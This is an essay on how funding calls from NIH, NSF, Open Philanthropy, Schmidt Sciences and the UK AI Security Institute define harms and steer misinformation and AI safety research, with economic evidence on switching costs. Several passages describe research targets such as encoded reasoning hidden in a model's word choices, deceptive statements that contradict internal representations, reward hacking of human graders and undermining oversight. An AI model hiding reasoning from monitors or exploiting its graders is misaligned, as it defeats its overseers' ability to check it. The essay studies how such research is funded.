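# How funders' definitions of harm shape what safety research builds and measures

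## From a named harm to a measured one

Governments, foundations and companies pay for much of the research on online misinformation and artificial intelligence (AI) safety. When they offer funding, they often name the harms they want studied, such as false claims about vaccines, or AI systems that help people break into computer networks. Researchers then turn some of those names into labelled examples, tests and software. When a funder names a harm, what changes in the research that follows?

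### The vocabulary

A harm category is a named class of bad outcome that people use to decide what to study or count. One example is health misinformation, such as posts in which people claim that a vaccine causes infertility or that drinking bleach cures an infection. A health agency that wants research on such posts might publish a call for proposals, an invitation to apply for money that states topics and conditions. US agencies also use the terms "request for applications" and "solicitation". *Types of Funding Opportunity Announcements (FOAs)*, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), defines a request for applications by its contents: a well-defined scientific area, the programme's objectives, the estimated money and number of awards, and a date for applying.

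This is targeted funding because the agency reserves the money for a topic it has chosen. Under investigator-initiated funding, researchers propose the topic. NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, lets applicants for its targeted money choose their project, but only within the topics in the notice. It ranks applications mostly by reviewers' scores and funds them in order until the reserved sum runs out, though staff may skip one application to fund another that fits a priority better. Under rules like these, a proposal on vaccine rumours competes with other proposals on health misinformation, but not with proposals on malaria. If it is rejected, the applicants can submit the same project as an investigator-initiated application, but no money is then reserved for its topic.

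A team that wins the grant still has to decide what counts as a false health claim. This step is called operationalisation, which means turning a concept into something people can label or count. There is usually more than one way to do it, so teams that would all describe their subject as health misinformation can end up measuring different things. Suppose someone posts, "My aunt had the vaccine and died a week later." A team that labels only literal falsehoods will mark the post as true if those events happened. A team that also considers what a post implies will label it misinformation. Another team might not read posts at all, and instead count every link to a website on a list of unreliable ones.

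AI safety researchers face the same problem with "misalignment", which roughly means that an AI system's behaviour departs from what people intended. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the 2026 research agenda of Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, includes how to define misalignment in measurable terms among its priority questions. The foundation also wants evidence of construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is named for.

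With a labelling rule, the health team can build a dataset (a collection of examples, often with labels), which might be several thousand posts, each marked false or genuine. The team can use the posts to train a classifier, a program that assigns items to categories. It can also set some posts aside as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems.

The scoring rule involves a choice too. Suppose we test three programs on a benchmark of 1,000 posts, 100 of which are false.

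| Program | Posts it flags | Flagged posts that are false | False posts it catches | Posts it labels correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict classifier | 60 | 54 | 54% | 94.8% |
| Loose classifier | 200 | 90 | 90% | 88.0% |
| Program that never flags anything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 90.0% |

If the benchmark's designers rank programs by the share of posts labelled correctly, the strict classifier comes first and the loose one ranks below a program that flags nothing. If they rank by the share of false posts caught, the loose classifier comes first by a wide margin. Neither ranking accounts for how many people read a post or acted on it, so a false post with ten readers counts as much as one with ten million.

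### From the funder's list to someone else's test

A funder names a harm, and its call for proposals sets the limits of what counts. Researchers decide whether to apply. Those who win funding turn the harm into a test with labels and a score, and other people build systems that raise the score. Eventually, someone with no connection to the grant reuses the test.

In the health example, the limits might be "false claims about vaccines on social media". That wording excludes a supplement seller's misleading advertisement and a rumour spread by private message, however much damage they do.

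Researchers don't always apply when a funder issues a call. NIAID advises them to consider whether their expertise matches the announcement, how much money it has reserved and who else is likely to compete. Jon Lorsch, who oversees NIH's outside grants, wrote in *NIH's Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape* (2026) that some of the agency's calls had drawn very few applications or none, and gave this as one reason to publish fewer of them. By contrast, a company call similar to the health example drew more than 1,000 applications. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million in total and gave researchers less than three weeks to apply. Grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, so the full amount would cover 20 grants of the largest size or 400 of the smallest. Most applicants therefore wrote a proposal to fit OpenAI's category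 and received no money. Any estimate of what the call changed depends on whether they did the work anyway, which is unknown.

That call also shows that measurement can enter before the research begins. OpenAI asked for "clear deliverables (datasets, evals, rubrics)", where an eval is a test of an AI system and a rubric is a guide for grading its answers. It would also accept other kinds of findings, such as on mental health slang that classifiers may miss. A funder that asks for a dataset is asking researchers to turn the harm into something they can measure, even if it leaves the details to them.

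Once a benchmark exists, developers can work towards it and raise their scores without reducing harm. If most of the false posts in the health dataset mention vaccines and most of the genuine ones do not, a classifier can score well by reacting to the word "vaccine", but it will wrongly flag the clinic's post announcing its opening hours. Schmidt Sciences asks researchers for evaluations that stay informative when developers optimise against them.

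A funder's choice can spread furthest through reuse. A social media company might adopt the health benchmark to pick its moderation software, and its engineers would have no reason to look up the original call. AI safety has real cases of reuse. Coefficient Giving reported in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it had supported Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks from Stanford University, and LAB-Bench, a benchmark for biology, and that evaluators were now using both to check advanced AI models before release. Coefficient was appealing to other donors and had picked its successes, so this is good evidence that reuse happens but doesn't show how often.

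Definitions can also pass from researchers to funders. Researchers may have been labelling health posts for years before an agency takes an interest, and it may then borrow their definition. Schmidt Sciences drew on experts in universities, companies and nonprofits when it wrote its agenda. A match between a funder's call and the papers that follow is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the funder supplied the idea.

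### Who pays, and how

The two large US science agencies are NIH, for medical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), for most other fields. Both accept topics that researchers propose and publish targeted calls, and outside experts review the applications. NIH has recently moved away from targeted calls. It had more than 800 funding opportunities open at the start of 2025 and fewer than 500 at the end, according to Lorsch, who says that this does not mean fewer grants. NIH now also publishes Highlighted Topics, which draw attention to an area of science without directing applicants to a particular call, deadline or budget, according to NIH's *What Are the Differences Between Highlighted Topics and Funding Opportunities?* (2025). If health misinformation appeared on such a list, NIH would have named the harm without reserving money for it.

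Defence agencies buy research more like a customer with a specification. At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a programme manager sets a technical goal, pays several teams to pursue it and checks their progress against the programme's measures. Before any team began work, a DARPA-style programme on false health claims might require a detector that catches a set share of false posts while keeping false alarms under a set rate.

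Government AI institutes are newer. The UK AI Security Institute both tests advanced models and gives grants. Its parent department, DSIT (2025), put the institute's total budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the institute's Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and gives particular weight to the institute's priority areas. Shortlisted applicants revise their full proposals with a member of its staff. The funder may therefore have some of its influence after the call is public, and comparing the call with the finished paper would not reveal that influence.

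Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest AI safety funder among foundations. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) says that it compares causes by how many people they affect and how deeply, how much progress philanthropic money could bring, and how little of that money they already attract. The last criterion steers it towards harms that few other donors fund work on, where its own definitions will meet less competition. It also depends less on calls for proposals than the agencies do. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, reports that Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research, so those grants may have no public call to examine. Schmidt Sciences, by contrast, published a call alongside its 2026 agenda,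 with grants of up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to $5 million or more in another. It lists fit with the agenda among its criteria for choosing between proposals.

Companies give cash, as OpenAI did for mental health, or access to their own products. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for adapting AI models. Its suggested topics included classifiers that pick out hazardous material in training data. Such credits favour questions that researchers can study with Tinker, and would be of little use for an interview study of people who believed a false health claim.

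OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, also makes grants. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026), who chairs its board, expected it to spend at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programmes, from curing diseases to what it calls AI resilience. Taylor's update, published in March, listed three initial areas for resilience: children and youth, biosecurity, and the safety of AI models. The later plan from Zaremba, who heads the resilience programme, also included cybersecurity (*Resilience in the age of AI*). Researchers may use datasets built from a funder's list of harms for years, even though the list can change within months.

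Several funders can also share one call. Governments, foundations and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, fund the UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project*. Its first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects. When funders pool their money like this, it is hard to say whose definition of the problem the researchers are following.

### Three claims that people run together

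"Funders shape research" can mean that funders change how much researchers work on a harm, how they define it, or how they measure it, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The quantity of research is the easiest to count but still easy to get wrong. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, and attributes the increase partly to a detailed call for proposals. Research may have grown by less than spending, since some grantees might have found other money for the same work. The UK AI Security Institute tries to guard against this by asking Challenge Fund applicants for research that would not happen without the grant, though applicants have a strong incentive to say that theirs would not. The CEO's letter also notes that more capable AI had made safety experiments easier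 by early 2025, which would have drawn in researchers with or without a call.

A better test compares researchers who won targeted money with similar researchers who did not. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funding works, set up a project along these lines because it saw little evidence on the relative benefits of targeted and investigator-initiated funding. In the method that RoRI's *Portfolios* describes, researchers place the publications of grant winners on a map of more than 4,000 topics and look for a lasting shift. Such a map could show scientists moving into health misinformation, but not what they meant by the term.

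Testing whether a funder's definition of harm shaped research requires reading the funding calls alongside the papers and checking which came first. Counting publications can miss a change in what researchers study. The number of papers on false health claims, for example, might stay level for a decade while their subject narrows from bad medical advice of every kind to vaccine rumours on social media.

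A small grant can change how a harm is measured without changing the number of researchers or their stated definition. For example, funding one benchmark may determine which posts count as false in every later comparison. A funder can also influence measurement through its standards of evidence. Schmidt Sciences warns applicants that a proposal for a new benchmark is unlikely to succeed without a credible argument that the test is valid. This condition applies whichever harm the applicant studies.

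## How a call for proposals defines a harm

### Where the categories come from

The topic of an NIH request for applications may come from well outside the agency. In the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers reports that the NIH staff who manage these requests described two forces behind them, one political and one programmatic.

Political pressure on NIH begins in Congress, which sets the agency's budget each year. In the reports that accompany the spending bills, members urge NIH to support research on particular diseases or fields. These passages are usually called soft earmarks. Staff told Myers that phone calls and visits often reinforce the written requests.

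Some of these passages follow lobbying by patients' groups. Hegde and Sampat (2015), in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, studied groups that campaign on rare diseases and found that more lobbying was associated with more soft earmarks. The earmarks were associated with NIH funding only through the special mechanisms that steer money to particular diseases, which make up less than a third of the agency's grants. According to *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding*, a summary from Hegde's business school, NYU Stern, the study covered 955 diseases from 1998 to 2008, and the overall effect was 3% to 15% of NIH's new spending on rare diseases.

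These are correlations, and a single medical advance could prompt the lobbying, the earmark and the grants. Lobbying also rose with the burden of a disease, and was more likely to accompany a change in funding when the scientific prospects were better. Hegde and Sampat therefore suggest that the groups may be giving officials useful information, and that their influence does not necessarily distort public science.

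NIH staff can widen a topic before researchers see it. After the Zika outbreak of 2016 and 2017, Congress named the virus as a research topic, and NIH asked for a Zika vaccine in a request for applications. Myers notes that the same request also asked for countermeasures against many other pathogens, including drug-resistant bacteria and other emerging viruses.

The programmatic force is the staff's search for "portfolio gaps", areas of science in which NIH has no active grants. In a remark that Myers quotes, Thomas Insel, who directed NIH's mental health institute, said requests could support risky science that might do badly in ordinary review, "open up fields that have been relatively neglected", and build integrated programmes that unsolicited applications might never produce. A gap isn't proof of neglect, though, since researchers may have looked at the area and found little they could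 do.

Myers expects staff to pick topics that scientists like less than average. He expects Congress to tend toward topics that scientists like more, because disease lobbying follows scientific opportunity. This matters for his estimates of how much money it takes to change a researcher's direction, since it should take more to move someone to an unpopular topic.

Funders of misinformation and AI safety research also take categories from other people. NSF chooses topics for its Convergence Accelerator, a programme meant to turn research into usable products, through what it calls an ideation process. For a 2021 topic on trust and authenticity in communication, NSF (2021) cited two workshops from the year before, one on inauthentic behaviour online and one on health misinformation. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) consulted its technical advisers for its *Request for Proposals* (2025)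 on technical AI safety, where it concedes that its list leans towards areas its grant evaluators already know. In a second *Request for Proposals* from the same year, on capability evaluations, it credits several of its open questions to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had published its own list of priorities. Researchers whom Open Philanthropy funded to study those questions were therefore working partly from another funder's list.

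### What six calls ask for

Once a funder has chosen a topic, it has to decide what the topic covers. The table compares the two Open Philanthropy calls and the NSF topic (Track F) with three other documents. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024) is a guide for applicants to a UK AISI grants programme. The other two are Schmidt Sciences' draft research agenda, *SAFE-AI* (2024), and its 2026 agenda on trustworthy AI.

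| Call | Harm named | What is excluded | Output required | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, capability evaluations, 2025 | AI capabilities that could lead to a global catastrophe | Benchmarks with no catastrophic threat behind them, or for systems that are not agents | In the main strand, a benchmark | High scores are strong evidence of real danger |
| Open Philanthropy, technical AI safety, 2025 | AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them | Varies by area; one rules out hallucinations and mistakes | Varies across 21 research areas | Varies; often a better result than a strong simpler method |
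| UK systemic AI safety examples, 2024 | AI risks to society's systems and infrastructure | Work on the AI model itself | No fixed form | Impact, supported by evidence |
| Schmidt Sciences, draft agenda, 2024 | AI behaviour that might cause harm | Catastrophic risk, red-teaming, policy and ethics, conventional formal verification, new safety methods | Testing methods and benchmarks | Methods work across many models and outlast current ones |
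| Schmidt Sciences, agenda, 2026 | Misalignment and related failures | Policy, content authenticity, model safeguards, generic capability tests | Measurements, interventions and methods of oversight | Tests predict real behaviour; interventions still work in new conditions |
| NSF, Track F, 2021 | Threats to communication systems, including inaccurate information | Work that does not match the track's goals | A prototype or other deliverable | Progress against milestones; benefit to society at national scale |

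To be eligible under the capability call, a new benchmark must test something directly relevant to a global catastrophic risk, which Open Philanthropy describes in a footnote as a risk of harm on an enormous scale, such as a threat to billions of lives. Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in four kinds of capability: automating AI research, mastering unfamiliar hostile environments, undermining human oversight, and attacking computer systems. Its 2023 call for benchmarks was not limited to catastrophic risks.

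Schmidt Sciences had drawn nearly the opposite boundary a few months earlier. In its draft agenda, the foundation noted that "AI safety" is not a well-defined term. It excluded catastrophic risk, including biological weapons and cybersecurity capabilities, and offered to fund evaluations of the weaknesses that keep language models out of industries such as healthcare and education. Its examples included inaccuracy, hate speech and breaches of privacy. A researcher with a benchmark for cyberattacks and one with a benchmark for medical accuracy could both say they worked on AI safety, but neither benchmark would have been eligible for funding from both funders.

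Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety proposals excludes some model failures because of why they happen. Its guide to research areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), includes an area on unintentional misalignment and jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model break its developer's rules. Applicants in this area must look for inputs that lead a model to competently pursue an undesirable goal. Cases where models "merely hallucinate", misunderstand or make a mistake do not count. Open Philanthropy considers a model's pursuit of a goal competent if its actions serve that goal at several points in time, or across variations of the situation. It admits that the line is not sharp, but considers the distinction important because it expects incompetent failures to fade as models become more capable.

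That forecast may be right about the error rate and still mislead about the harm. If a chatbot's error rate on medical questions falls from 5% to 1% while the number of questions grows from one million to ten million, wrong answers double from 50,000 to 100,000. Open Philanthropy, however, wanted to find out whether developers can make a model follow rules at all, not to minimise wrong answers, and a misremembered fact is little evidence about that.

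The UK programme decided eligibility by where researchers proposed to intervene. The guide uses the example of AI-generated misinformation. A project to train a model to be more factual is out of scope, but a project to build people's trust in legitimate content, even when AI output is often unreliable, is in scope. Both projects address the same harm, so a count of grants for "AI misinformation" would not show which kind of project was eligible.

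NSF left more of the definition to its applicants. In a bulletin announcing the programme, NSF (2021) called misinformation a danger to families, communities and businesses, and quoted its social science head, Arthur Lupia, calling the problem "one of the defining scientific challenges of our time". Track F, later the subject of a political dispute, covered all public information, with health, climate and news as examples. The threats ranged from hackers disrupting a network to false claims spreading quickly. But NSF told projects to define their own concepts, and warned that standards of trust and notions of authenticity may differ between populations.

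A funder can also change what it will fund. Schmidt Sciences' 2024 draft ruled out new methods for making models safer, such as better fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model's behaviour). By 2026, one of the foundation's three aims included interventions that control what AI systems learn. It had also narrowed its blanket exclusion of catastrophic risk to direct tests of certain dangerous capabilities that required security clearance or access to dangerous materials. The foundation now called misalignment a "unifying lens", although it still wanted work on other failures. A laboratory that had planned around the 2024 draft would have found some of its work easier to fund in 2026 and some of it harder.

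The required outputs shape research as well. For a benchmark, Open Philanthropy set four conditions besides catastrophic relevance. The benchmark must test agents, meaning AI systems that can pursue complex goals with limited supervision. It must have construct validity, meaning its scores track real-world performance. It should be hard enough to stay useful as models improve, which will probably require tasks that challenge the world's best experts and take them days or more. Open Philanthropy cited FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, as an example of how quickly a benchmark can become outdated. The leading models scored under 2% when it was released, and OpenAI's o3 had since scored 25%. Finally, the researchers must follow good scientific practice, such as keeping some test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

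NSF asked for something people could use. A team could receive up to $750,000 for the first year, which included nine months of training in subjects such as user research and pitching. Only teams from this first phase could compete for up to $5 million over the next two years. NSF staff would meet each winning team about four times a year, and reviewers would judge its progress after 12 months to decide whether it received the second year's money. Under this timetable, a browser tool that flags doubtful claims is a safer proposal than a ten-year study of why people believe them.

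### One wrong answer, six calls

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a small child, and the chatbot confidently gives the adult dose. Whether a researcher can get funding to study this answer depends on what they propose to find out.

Schmidt Sciences' 2024 draft is the easiest fit. The foundation listed accuracy and reliability among the things it wanted to evaluate, and healthcare among the industries of interest, so a well-designed benchmark of dosing questions would qualify. A project to retrain the chatbot would not qualify, because that is a new method for improving safety. A search for the prompts that trigger the error would not qualify either if it amounted to red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults.

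NSF wrote Track F in 2021, before ChatGPT's public release, and described information passing from content platforms to consumers. The chatbot's dosing answer still counts as inaccurate health information that harms people, and the wording doesn't require anyone to have intended harm. The possible deliverables NSF listed included tools that help people interpret what they read, so a team might have proposed a service that checks a chatbot's medical claims against a trusted source. A paper reporting how often the chatbot gets doses wrong would not have been enough by itself.

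The UK guide comes closest to describing the case. Its sample problem statement covers how to classify and monitor people's reliance on AI models, and which tools might support adequate reliance on legal and medical information from them. According to the statement, existing benchmarks such as MedQA, a set of medical questions, measure what models can do, but data on how people use the models are lacking. A team could therefore use the grant to study how many parents follow a chatbot's dosing advice without checking it, but not to make the advice more accurate.

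A plain accuracy benchmark for a chatbot's dosing advice would probably not qualify under Schmidt Sciences' 2026 agenda, which excludes generic capability evaluations without a clear link to safety. A researcher could instead ask whether a test of medical answers predicts how the chatbot behaves with real patients, since the foundation wants evidence of this kind and mentions healthcare. The researcher could also ask whether the chatbot has learned to aim at pleasing users instead of informing them, and how to distinguish that from ordinary error or confusion.

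In a separate 2026 call on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour, which it defines as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. A chatbot that gives the adult dose despite having the child's dose stored in its network meets this definition, but one that never learned the child's dose probably doesn't. The foundation also counts claims made with a misleading level of confidence, so a chatbot that internally represents the dose as uncertain but sounds certain could qualify without knowing the right answer.

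Open Philanthropy's technical safety call covers several research areas. The wrong dose doesn't fit the first, unintentional misalignment, because it looks like a hallucination or a mistake. Another area, reward hacking of human oversight, concerns models that learn to exploit the people who grade them. If graders had rewarded confident medical answers because they couldn't spot the errors, and the chatbot had learned to produce more of them, a study of that process would fit. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, might also fit the call if it could warn that the chatbot was about to state a falsehood. Open Philanthropy was especially interested in probes that track truth, and required applicants to compare them with strong alternatives.

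A benchmark of dosing errors fits the capability call least well, because even a thousand wrong doses would not threaten billions of lives, and a chatbot answering a single question isn't working as an agent. However, Open Philanthropy would also consider research on evaluation in general if the findings could apply to dangerous capabilities. A team might use dosing questions to study how much a model's score changes with the wording of the prompt. The medical advice would then be only convenient test material, which the team could replace with tax questions.

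The danger to the child is the same in all three cases, but the datasets would have little in common. For the 2024 Schmidt draft, a team would collect dosing questions with correct answers. For the UK programme, it would record what parents do after reading a chatbot's reply. For the interpretability call, it would need recordings of a model's internal activity, matched with its statements. Someone who later searched for research on AI medical misinformation might find all three or only the first, depending on the search terms.

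### Narrow calls and their costs

The usual argument for a narrow call is that researchers would otherwise neglect some problems. NIH (2026), while cutting back on targeted calls, still described them as an important tool for specific scientific gaps and urgent public health needs. Open Philanthropy, for example, restricted one research area to encoded reasoning. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text may not reflect how they reached the answer. In encoded reasoning, the text carries hidden information that the model needs for the task. A model might, for example, store the result of a calculation by choosing whether to start with "Sure" or "Alright". Open Philanthropy restricted the area to this problem because it thought that other researchers had neglected it, and that it was both riskier than other forms of unfaithful reasoning and easier to fix.

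Narrow calls can also make results comparable. If ten teams each choose their own definition of dangerous medical advice, readers cannot use their error rates to tell which chatbot is safest. Open Philanthropy encouraged benchmark builders to use Inspect, a shared testing framework from UK AISI, and asked for comparisons with human professionals or novices where relevant. For research on finding the features that a model represents internally, it wanted applicants to test new techniques on an existing set of benchmarks where appropriate. It also said it would favour substantially new techniques in this area over small changes that raise an established score, to avoid crowding researchers into a small part of the field.

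Exclusions can also reflect a division of labour. Schmidt Sciences left out conventional formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to guarantee how a system behaves, partly because it doubted the method would work on the largest models. It also knew that ARIA, a British government research agency, planned to fund such work. Dividing the work this way is sensible if each funder knows what the others are doing. But a problem that every funder leaves to someone else gets no money, and readers couldn't find that gap from any single call.

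The main objection to targeted calls is that funders cannot list ideas they haven't thought of. NIH argues that the narrow scope of these calls can keep investigators from proposing novel or unexpected work. It had been moving towards broad standing invitations, called parent announcements, since at least August 2025, when it set out the plan in *Introducing Highlighted Topics* (2025).

In *The NOFO Graveyard*, Ginexi disputes the claim that narrow notices of funding opportunity (NOFOs) had taken over NIH. Ginexi points to decades of NIH data in which broad mechanisms fund most of the research, and concludes that targeted calls never crowded out investigators' own ideas. This is a good answer, but if targeted calls account for a small share of grants, cutting them frees little money for other work. The loss would fall mainly on the neglected topics the calls were meant to support, and a neglected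 topic may depend on a single call.

The objection is stronger in AI safety, where a few foundations and institutes pay for much of the work outside companies. When one of them bases its list on what its own evaluators know, as Open Philanthropy said it did, researchers with unfamiliar ideas have fewer other funders to apply to.

Most of these funders left room for proposals outside their lists. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some technical safety work beyond its 21 areas but said it would prioritize applications within them. In its capability call, it would consider a benchmark for an unlisted capability if the applicant could show, by describing specifically how the harm would occur, that the capability was necessary for a catastrophe. Schmidt Sciences said in 2026 that proposals need not match any of its questions word for word, but they had to advance the agenda's objectives, and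 it would not consider anything on its list of exclusions. In its 2024 draft, it promised only to revisit the exclusions later. NSF described its topics as examples but required every project to match the track's goals. The UK guide invited applicants to propose other important problems, as long as they did not propose to work on the model itself.

Competition may limit how much these invitations widen the range of proposals. UK AISI's launch post for the systemic safety programme, *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, listed AI-generated misinformation, critical infrastructure and labour market changes as possible subjects, followed by "and more". UK AISI received over 300 applications and made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each. With about a one-in-fifteen chance of success, an applicant has good reason to choose a problem the funder has already named.

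## How far targeted money moves researchers

Economists measure how much a funding call changes what researchers do by comparing what applicants published before the call with what they propose and publish afterwards. A list of grants isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether recipients changed direction to study the harm the funder named or were already studying it.

### The price of a new topic

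When scientists change topic, they give up time, equipment, knowledge and sometimes a subject they enjoy. These losses are the switching cost. A single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000 and may be of little use for studying another disease. The other losses are harder to see. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers inferred them from scientists' choices, much as one could use the extra pay people want for a distant job to estimate how much they dislike commuting.

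NIH suits this method because researchers can either propose their own topic or answer a request for applications. Requests vary in how close they are to each scientist's work and in the total money on offer, which Myers calls the purse. Myers paired about 140,000 potential applicants with the requests, making 20.2 million pairs, and recorded who applied to which request. On average, a scientist had about a one in 1,800 chance of applying to a given request.

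To score how close a scientist was to a request, Myers compared its text with the scientist's earlier papers. He used the algorithm behind the "related articles" feature of PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical papers. For two documents a and b, the score is

similarity(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1 / f(j))

The sum runs over topics j, where f(j) is how often topic j occurs across all documents and λ(j, x) rises with the number of times it occurs in document x. Both weights contain the square root of 1/f(j), so their product contains 1/f(j), and a topic that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the score for the same amount of use. The score therefore rises a lot when two documents both mention flaviviruses, the family that includes Zika and dengue, but barely when both mention patients. Scientists wrote the papers before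 the request came out, so they could not have tailored them to it.

Myers then modelled the decision to apply:

expected payoff = W(s, p, n, X, ξ) − C(s, X, ξ)

Scientists apply if the payoff is better than entering the open competitions or not applying at all. W is the award value a scientist can expect, and C is the cost of entering the competition. Both depend on s, the similarity between the scientist's past work and the request. p is the purse, and n is the number of rivals the scientist expects. X covers visible features such as the year and the NIH institute, and ξ covers whatever else scientists like or dislike about the request.

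A scientist who is close to the topic has less to learn, which lowers C, and can probably write a stronger proposal, which raises W. Myers doesn't separate these effects, so his estimate of the cost of moving includes both the expense of learning an unfamiliar topic and the lower chance of winning a grant in it.

A large purse attracts rivals, and scientists who expect many rivals may stay away, which makes them look less interested in money than they are. The number of rivals, n, is difficult to measure because Myers could not observe how many each scientist expected. He therefore predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the purse and the similarity score, and used the sum of everyone else's chances as n. The method works if one scientist's closeness to a topic affects another's decision only by making the first a likelier competitor. It would fail if scientists near a topic also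 tended to tell each other about requests, but the applicants Myers spoke to gave no sign that this mattered.

After correcting for rivals, a purse one standard deviation larger raised the chance of applying by about 4 in 10,000, compared with 2.4 in 10,000 without the correction. (A standard deviation measures spread; in a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of cases lie within one of the average.) A similarity score one standard deviation higher raised the chance by 17.5 in 10,000, more than four times as much. Much of the similarity effect comes from the scientists nearest the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the paper, being in the top percentile of similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

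The ratio of the two effects gives the amount of money needed to move researchers a given distance. Myers's (2024) lecture slides, *The Economics of Science*, put the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding changes similarity by about 1%. Moving a scientist's next project by one standard deviation takes roughly a fourfold increase in expected funding.

One standard deviation is a short move. Myers illustrates it with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An unusually close next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. An average one would be a trial of a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, again in rhesus monkeys, and a distant one would be a laboratory method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. It would take the fourfold increase to get the virologist to choose the average project over the close one, even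 though both test a vaccine against a virus in monkeys.

In the 2018 draft of the paper, Myers estimated that moving a researcher by one standard deviation would cost an extra $1 million a year. The average award in his comparison of grant sizes was $399,237 in the first year, including overheads. Quadrupling that would add about $1.2 million, for a total of about $1.6 million. The draft's figure is a little lower, probably because his main analysis leaves out overheads. Grants averaged $1.91 million over their full life, so quadrupling one would add about $5.7 million. With $8 million in the first year, a funder could pay for 20 ordinary grants, or for five large enough to move a researcher by one standard deviation.

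Expected funding is the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder can also raise it by accepting a larger share of proposals. A one-in-five chance of $400,000 is worth $80,000, while a four-in-five chance is worth $320,000. But a funder that accepts four proposals in five gives up most of its ability to choose between them.

### What NIH gets for the extra money

Myers also studied the switching cost by comparing targeted and open grants. Without a switching cost, scientists would crowd into any request that paid better than the open competitions until the advantage disappeared. But some advantage remained. Targeted applications were further from the applicants' earlier work, and they were more likely to win and received larger awards. Their first-year awards were about 9% larger than open awards in the same research area and year, and about 22% larger when Myers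 compared awards to the same scientist. On this reasoning, the remaining advantage is what NIH pays scientists to change topic.

Some of the targeted money may compensate researchers for working on the less popular topics that Myers expects NIH staff to choose, so drawing them to a fashionable topic could cost less.

Targeted money may also produce more research. In the 2018 draft, Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be quite similar. The published version suggests that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than offset the extra cost. In the data on 29,488 open and 4,949 targeted applications, the two groups had nearly identical records before the funding decision, averaging about 17 papers as first or last author. Afterward, targeted applicants averaged 10.3 such papers and open applicants 9.0, counting both those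 who won grants and those who didn't. Myers also estimates that winning a targeted grant leads to as many papers as winning an open one, or more, with no clear difference in the standing of the journals.

I would not extend this conclusion to a much larger programme. Myers limits it to the scale at which NIH was using requests for applications at the time, and the applications in the comparison are mostly from around 2004. An agency that issued five times as many requests would run short of scientists already working close to the requested topics.

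 Among the scientists who did win, the change of direction lasted: Myers found that their redirections persisted after the award.

### Energy research and a programme that recruits outsiders

For years, most causal evidence on how funding affects research topics came from the health sciences. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, extended it to clean energy, using grants from the US Department of Energy and NSF. They compared the text of each funded scientist's publications, before and after the award, with the topic of the grant, and did the same for a matched control group of comparable scientists.

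The controls matter because the topics a whole field studies can change over time. If battery research is growing, many chemists will write more about batteries whether or not they win a grant. Suppose the similarity between a funded chemist's work and the grant topic rises from 20 to 30, while the score for a matched chemist without the grant rises from 20 to 24. The grant's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, which is 6, rather than the full 10.

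Popp and colleagues found that funded scientists moved closer to the grant topic than their controls did. The shift was largest under the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a Department of Energy programme that explicitly tries to attract scientists who are new to clean energy. It was smaller under the general calls of NSF's traditional directorates.

Matching scientists by publication record doesn't account for their plans. A chemist who has already decided to work on batteries has a reason to apply for a battery grant, while a control with the same record may not have made that decision, so part of the measured shift could have happened without the money. Some of the shift is also nearly automatic, since papers from a grant usually resemble the grant's topic.

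The difference between the programmes is more informative, but it also needs careful interpretation. Under a general call, scientists can propose a topic close to their last paper, whereas ARPA-E looks for people whose past work is further from the topics it funds. Its larger effect is good evidence that an agency can bring outsiders into a field if it tries to, but weaker evidence that a given scientist is more likely to change topic for a dollar from ARPA-E than for a dollar from NSF.

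Established researchers who switch to a new priority speed up progress there but leave their previous subjects behind, according to the Sloan Foundation, which funded research by Popp and Acuna on this question. A count of clean energy papers would show the added work in that field but not the work lost in others.

### When the whole publication record barely changes

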